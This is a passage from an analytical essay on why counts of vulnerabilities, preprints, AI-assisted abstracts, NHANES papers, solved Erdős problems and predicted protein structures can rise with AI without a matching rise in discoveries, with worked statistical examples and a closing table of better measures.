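| Months after the change | Flaws found per month |
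|---|---|
| 0 | 16,000 |
| 12 | 11,400 |
| 24 | 8,500 |
| 48 | 5,700 |
| Long run | 4,000 |

The count quadruples, about as much as the real count did in 2026, and then falls back to its starting level, even though AI is still searching four times as well. In the long run, the count equals the number of new flaws, however good the search is, so a later fall would not mean that automation had stopped. An analyst who took the first year's slope as the new normal would greatly overestimate later counts.

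Several things could delay or prevent the fall. Stronger models may find flaws that earlier ones could not, which would add to the stock of flaws available to be found. Searchers can move from browsers to the enormous amount of software that nobody has examined closely. If AI leads people to write more faulty code, the count would settle at a higher level. However, Help Net Security points out that many flaws in throwaway AI-written programs never reach a CVE database.

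Growth slowed in the autumn. The monthly total rose 26 percent in August, 22 percent in September and 14 percent in October, and IPinfo counts just over 17,000 vulnerabilities in the NVD for both October and November. Running out of undiscovered flaws would produce this pattern, but so would a shortage of people to check, patch and publish the flaws that are found. If flaws were running out, the queues for this work should shorten, but Anthropic's list of possible flaws grew from 23,019 to 37,966 by November. VulnCheck had estimated that clearing the list at its earlier size would take about 2.4 years. At least for that source, the growing backlog points to a shortage of people rather than flaws.

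## Counts of papers and solved problems

A paper can be published without containing any discovery, whereas a published vulnerability is at least supposed to be a real flaw. Language models also make papers much faster to write. If a paper takes 70 days of research and 30 of writing, halving the writing time lets a researcher finish one every 85 days instead of every 100, so output rises by 18 percent. Discoveries rise too if the researcher spends the saved time on more research. But the paper count would also rise if they divided the same research among more papers, or wrote up weak results that they would once have left unpublished.

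*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026), an analysis of scientific writing, accepts that language models have made scientists more productive but concludes that research has so far followed established trends.

### Submissions to arXiv

arXiv is a free online archive where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers, usually before peer review. Its own tally, *Monthly Submissions* (2026), had reached 2,980,812 by 12 March 2026. A month earlier, Woit (2026), in *Looks Like it is Happening…*, had reported that submissions in theoretical high-energy physics had nearly doubled, and wondered whether AI was writing the extra papers. The table gives his first counts and the corrected ones.

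| Period | Date used | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Latest version | 583 | 531 | 626 | 659 | 1,137 |
| January | First version | 510 | 490 | 501 | 544 | 617 |
| 1 to 15 February | Latest version | 299 | 266 | 271 | 333 | 581 |
| 1 to 15 February | First version | 255 | 221 | 280 | 276 | 311 |

Most of the surge appeared because Woit had searched by the date of each paper's latest version, which changes when the author revises it. In a field with 100 new papers a month, each revised once after six months, such a search finds 100 papers for any month more than six months ago. All of them are revisions, because the papers first posted in that month now have a later date. For each of the last six months, the search finds 200 papers, made up of 100 revisions and 100 new papers that haven't been revised yet. The field's output therefore appears to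 have doubled in the last six months, no matter when the search is run.

A reader of Woit's blog spotted the problem. Chang (2026), in *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications*, used an AI coding tool to reproduce Woit's counts within minutes, then repeated the searches by original date. arXiv's monthly chart counts only new submissions, so it doesn't have this problem.

Counted by original date, the number of papers in the two periods combined rose 13 percent, from 820 in 2025 to 928 in 2026. Woit called this a signal of two to three standard deviations, which is right if papers arrive independently. But the yearly totals vary more than independent arrivals would. A straight line fitted to the totals for 2022 to 2025 predicts about 828 papers for 2026, and the actual figure is about 1.5 standard errors higher. With only four years to fit the line, the difference would have to be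 4.3 standard errors to be significant at the 5 percent level.

arXiv's rules also affect the count. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder commented that the archive's endorsement and moderation rules had changed so much that its statistics were hard to interpret. Rejections can hide a rise in submissions. If authors send in 1,200 papers a month instead of 600, and moderators reject half instead of 5 percent, the number posted rises only from 570 to 600. Another reader reported that arXiv had begun to list revisions in this field with their full abstracts, which gives authors a reason to revise more often.

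Kevin Zhou, who reads everything posted in his small area of particle physics, noticed a drop in the number of interesting papers before he noticed a rise in the total. He wrote that obviously AI-generated papers had increased from about one a month to one a week during 2025. This is one reader's impression, but it illustrates how the number of papers could rise without an increase in discoveries.

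### Authors who adopt a language model

Following individual researchers gives better evidence than a total, because people who use AI can be compared with people who don't. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this using papers from January 2018 to June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities). They left out arXiv's main AI categories, which were growing quickly for other reasons.

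They inferred the use of AI from the wording of each paper's abstract:

1. Count how often each word appears in the sentences of abstracts from 2022, before ChatGPT.
2. Have the language model GPT-3.5 rewrite those abstracts, and count again.
3. For each later abstract, find the mixture of human and AI sentences that best explains its words.
4. Treat the paper as AI-assisted if the AI share of the mixture is above 10 percent.

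If a single word appears in 1 percent of human sentences, 5 percent of AI-rewritten ones and 2 percent of new ones, about a quarter of the new sentences look AI-written. The real method combines evidence from many words.

An author counted as an adopter from their first AI-assisted paper. The comparison group consisted of authors with no such paper by June 2024, each assigned a random date in place of an adoption date. Everyone in the study had posted at least four papers between 2018 and 2021. The researchers compared papers per month using difference-in-differences, adjusting for each author's usual output and for changes that affected all authors. They left out the month of adoption because adopters post a paper in that month by definition.

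| Archive | Main estimate of the rise | Extra papers a year, linear model | Average papers in 2022 | Linear estimate as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 36% | 0.83 | 2.38 | 35% |
| bioRxiv | 53% | 0.66 | 1.65 | 40% |
| SSRN | 60% | 0.55 | 1.83 | 30% |

The main model suits counts better than the linear one, but the size of the effect depends on the model, as the difference between their SSRN estimates shows. The direction of the effect is more consistent. On arXiv, output rose after adoption in 138 of 148 fields, and in all 86 fields with at least 200 authors. Including the AI papers that had been left out raised the arXiv estimate to 48 percent. In fields where papers most often have a single author, the estimate was 25 percent. Dividing the credit for each paper among its authors gave similar results, so larger teams do not explain the rise.

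In biology, output rose 89 percent for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, but 40 percent for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. An AI system that made it easier to write in English would produce this pattern, while one that mainly helped with experiments would be less likely to.

If AI saves only writing time, output can rise by 36 percent only if writing took at least 27 percent of the time spent on each paper, and by 89 percent only if it took at least 47 percent. Most biologists are unlikely to spend as much as 47 percent of their time on a paper writing it, so AI may have helped with other work too, each paper may contain less research, or the comparison may overstate the effect.

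### Whether adopters were already speeding up

Researchers who adopt AI may be those whose output was already rising. The usual check is to look for a rise before adoption. The result depends partly on how strictly Kusumegi and colleagues defined an AI-assisted paper.

| AI share needed | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% | 60% | 61% |
| 10% (main analysis) | 36% | 53% | 60% |
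| 20% | 30% | 33% | 53% |
| 50% | 20% | 16% | 43% |

With strict thresholds, output seems to start rising before the first detected use of AI. A different detection method also suggested an early jump on bioRxiv and SSRN. The researchers attribute this to late detection, since an author may use AI lightly for months before a paper crosses a high threshold. Late detection would also put some AI users in the comparison group and shrink the estimates, as the table shows. When the researchers left out authors whose use was unclear, the estimates stayed the same or rose. Their explanation is reasonable, but authors who sped up first and adopted AI afterwards would produce the same early rise.

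The comparison group has another weakness, because only people who keep posting papers can become adopters. Suppose 1,000 researchers each post two papers a year. At the end of 2022, 200 of them leave research, and half of the other 800 start using AI, which has no effect on their output. The 400 adopters still post two papers a year, but the comparison group contains the 400 remaining non-users and the 200 who left, so its average falls to 1.33. AI then appears to have made the adopters 50 percent more productive. This example is extreme because all 200 leave at the moment of adoption. If they left gradually, part of the gap would open earlier, and the check for an early rise might reveal it.

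Kusumegi and colleagues say that they do not identify a causal effect, and that the date when researchers adopt AI may depend on their productivity. Their results are good evidence that AI users post more papers, but weaker evidence for how many additional papers AI causes. The study does not measure discoveries.

### Polished writing as a sign of quality

AI has made it harder to limit a paper count to good papers, because complex writing, once a quick sign of quality, has become less reliable. Kusumegi and colleagues scored the complexity of each abstract from the length of its sentences and words. Complex abstracts went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among papers without signs of AI, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers.

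On arXiv, the study's coefficients imply that a 30-point increase in complexity was associated with 13 percent higher odds of publication for unassisted papers and 24 percent lower odds for assisted ones. Controlling for each paper's month and field shrinks both figures to about 6 percent. The reversal also appears in some 28,000 reviews of 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a large machine-learning conference, where the researchers used reviewers' scores instead of publication. A filter that favors polished prose because it was trained on older papers would now let more weak papers into the count.

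Counts that include only peer-reviewed papers can reflect journals' capacity more than the pace of research. A journal with room for 100 papers a month publishes 100 whether it receives 200 or 400.

### Extrapolating vocabulary from earlier years

The spread of AI writing is also a progress series, and measuring it requires an estimate of what papers would look like without AI. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) examined more than 15 million biomedical abstracts indexed in PubMed. They concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5 percent of the abstracts from 2024, and up to 40 percent in some groups of papers.

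An earlier draft, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024), sets out how they projected the frequency of each word:

expected 2024 frequency = 2022 frequency + 2 × (2022 frequency − 2021 frequency)

If a word's frequency fell between 2021 and 2022, the researchers assumed no further change. They skipped 2023 because ChatGPT might already have affected it. In the draft, 4.5 percentage points more abstracts than expected contained the word "potential", so AI must have altered at least 4.5 percent of abstracts. Combining words raised this minimum to about 11 percent, both for a list of 222 rare words and for a separate list of ten common ones.

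Two years is a very short baseline. When a word is becoming more common, the forecast triples any error in its 2022 frequency. Random error hardly matters with over a million abstracts a year, but a passing fashion for a word could distort its forecast. Kobak and colleagues therefore ran the same calculation for every year from 2013. No word exceeded its forecast by more than one percentage point until the Covid pandemic, when words such as "coronavirus" did. Almost all the excess words of the pandemic were about subject matter, while almost all those of 2024 were style words, mostly verbs and adjectives.

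Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, used a longer baseline, fitting a line to the five years from 2018 to 2022. They also found a higher minimum:

share of AI-assisted papers ≥ (actual frequency − expected frequency) ÷ (1 − expected frequency)

In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50 percent of abstracts, 17 points more than the expected 33 percent. AI can add the word only to the 67 percent of abstracts that would otherwise lack it, so at least 0.17 ÷ 0.67, or 25 percent, must have had AI help. With a large set of words that appears in nearly every AI-assisted text, the minimum should be close to the true share. For full papers, this method gave minimums of 19 percent in 2023, 52 percent in 2024, 77 percent in 2025 and 89 percent in December 2025.

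The counterfactual gets weaker each year because people may copy the style of language models in their own writing, or deliberately avoid words that sound like AI. Holzwarth and colleagues think these effects are smaller and slower than AI's direct effect, and their estimates broadly agree with surveys of researchers.

These figures measure the use of AI in writing up research and don't measure its use in the research itself. In passages of equal length, the estimated share was 68 percent in discussion sections and 32 percent in methods sections. The share also cannot exceed 100 percent, so if the spread of AI writing has been driving the growth in papers, that source of growth should soon run out unless better tools save each user more time.

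### A surge of papers from one health survey

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) collects interview, examination and laboratory data from about 10,000 Americans in each two-year round. Anyone can download the data, and free software extracts them automatically. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) searched for papers that used the survey to link one factor, such as a vitamin level, to one health condition.

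| Period | Papers found |
|---|---|
| 2014 to 2021 | about 4 a year |
| 2022 | 33 |
| 2023 | 82 |
| 2024, to 9 October | 190 |

At the rate of the first nine months, about 245 papers would have appeared in 2024. Output was then doubling roughly every eight months, and any reasonable test would detect the change of slope.

Language models cannot have started the growth, because the count had already risen eightfold in 2022 and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year. Suchak and colleagues suspect paper mills, businesses that sell low-quality or invented papers, and point to the ready-made software. They also found that 292 of the 316 papers from 2021 onwards had a lead author in China, compared with 2 of the 25 earlier ones, so local incentives to publish may have mattered. AI may well have helped to sustain the growth after 2022, but the counts do not show how much.

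The findings did not keep pace with the papers. The latest round of the survey has more than 700 variables. Testing all of them against one condition at the 5 percent level would give about 35 significant results by chance alone, enough for 35 papers. Suchak and colleagues looked at depression, for which they found 28 papers, each reporting a significant link. They applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which ranks the 28 p-values from smallest to largest and adjusts them:

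adjusted p-value = p-value × (28 ÷ rank) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/28)

The sum in the last bracket is about 3.93, so the largest p-value, 0.044, becomes 0.173. Only 13 of the 28 links still had p-values below 0.05. All four papers published before 2023 met this threshold, but only nine of the 24 published in 2023 and 2024 did. The number of papers therefore grew much faster than the number of results that passed the stricter test, though four early papers are too few for a firm comparison.

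The correction does not prove that the other 15 links are false. It may also be too lenient, since nobody knows how many combinations the researchers tried and did not publish. Of 14 papers on one measure of inflammation, ten used only part of the available data without explaining why. Trying different years of data makes it easier to find a significant result.

Some of the papers also repeated each other. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* counts NHANES papers that studied the same factor and condition as another paper. There were 12 in 2022 and 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Researchers published six papers on each of three pairs of factor and condition.

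Similar manuscripts have reportedly overwhelmed some journals, according to *More science friction for less science fiction* (Byrne and Stender, 2025). In response, the *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* set rules meant to keep such papers out. If other journals do the same, the curve could bend again, with the count falling steeply without any change in how fast people learn about health.

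### Solved problems in mathematics

A solved problem is closer to a discovery than a paper is, because others can check it. In a formally verified proof, a program such as Lean checks every logical step, which removes nearly all doubt about the logic. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, and verification doesn't show that a result is new, difficult or useful.

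The problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős have become a popular test of AI, partly because a public website records which are still open, meaning only that the site's maintainer, Thomas Bloom, knows of no solution. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, but it had found them in existing papers that Bloom did not know about. Such searches save mathematicians time, but a count of problems "solved by AI" would have risen by ten that month for work that people had done long before.

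Even with new proofs, the choice of problems affects the slope. Many problems stay open because few people have tried them. As with software flaws, a new model may quickly solve the easy ones, and the rate then drops back until a stronger model appears. Attention also affects the slope, since a famous list attracts more attempts from both people and machines.

Batch releases also make monthly counts depend on which date is used. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts at once. Counting them by publication date produces a spike that month, followed by almost nothing until the next release. If the work had taken six months at a steady pace, counting by production date would instead give about 120 manuscripts a month. Production dates are better for measuring how fast AI does mathematics, while publication dates show when other mathematicians could start to build on it.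 Only OpenAI knows the production dates.

The number of attempts is just as important. Solving 722 of 1,000 chosen problems would be a far greater achievement than solving 722 of 100,000, though the count of manuscripts would be the same. A better series would start with a random sample of open problems, fixed in advance after a thorough search for existing solutions. Each new model would get the same amount of computing for every problem, and independent mathematicians would check the answers.

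### Predicted and measured proteins

The gap between output and discovery is even wider in biology. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. In 2022 the company published predictions for over 200 million proteins, when laboratories had determined fewer than 200,000 structures by experiment. The count of known structures therefore rose a thousandfold if it includes predictions, but hardly changed if it includes only experimental results.

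An analyst could estimate AlphaFold's effect on experimental work by comparing proteins for which it gave a confident prediction with similar proteins for which it did not, before and after its release. This comparison doesn't depend on which laboratories chose to use the tool, so it avoids much of the selection problem in studies of authors. But a good prediction may lead researchers to move to proteins that still lack one, which would distort the comparison just as researchers changing fields would. The analyst would also have to report the total number of experimental structures and check whether researchers are using the newer ones to answer harder questions.

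### Which counts respond to discovery

Counts of solved problems and independently confirmed findings reflect the rate of discovery most directly, provided that someone sets the list of problems or the standard for confirmation beforehand. Most counts of papers depend at least as much on the effort of writing a paper, the rules of archives and the topics that attract attention as on the rate of discovery.

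| Count | What can raise it without more discovery | A more informative version |
|---|---|---|
| Preprints | Cheaper writing, looser moderation, thinner papers | New submissions by original date, with the number rejected |
| Peer-reviewed papers | More journals and faster reviewing | Expert ratings of a random sample from each year, with the dates hidden |
| Papers from an open dataset | Automated analysis and pressure to publish | Findings that hold up in a different dataset |
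| Solved problems | More attention, easier problems, existing solutions | Success rate on a fixed random sample with a fixed budget |
| Predicted structures | More computing time | Predictions that later experiments confirm |
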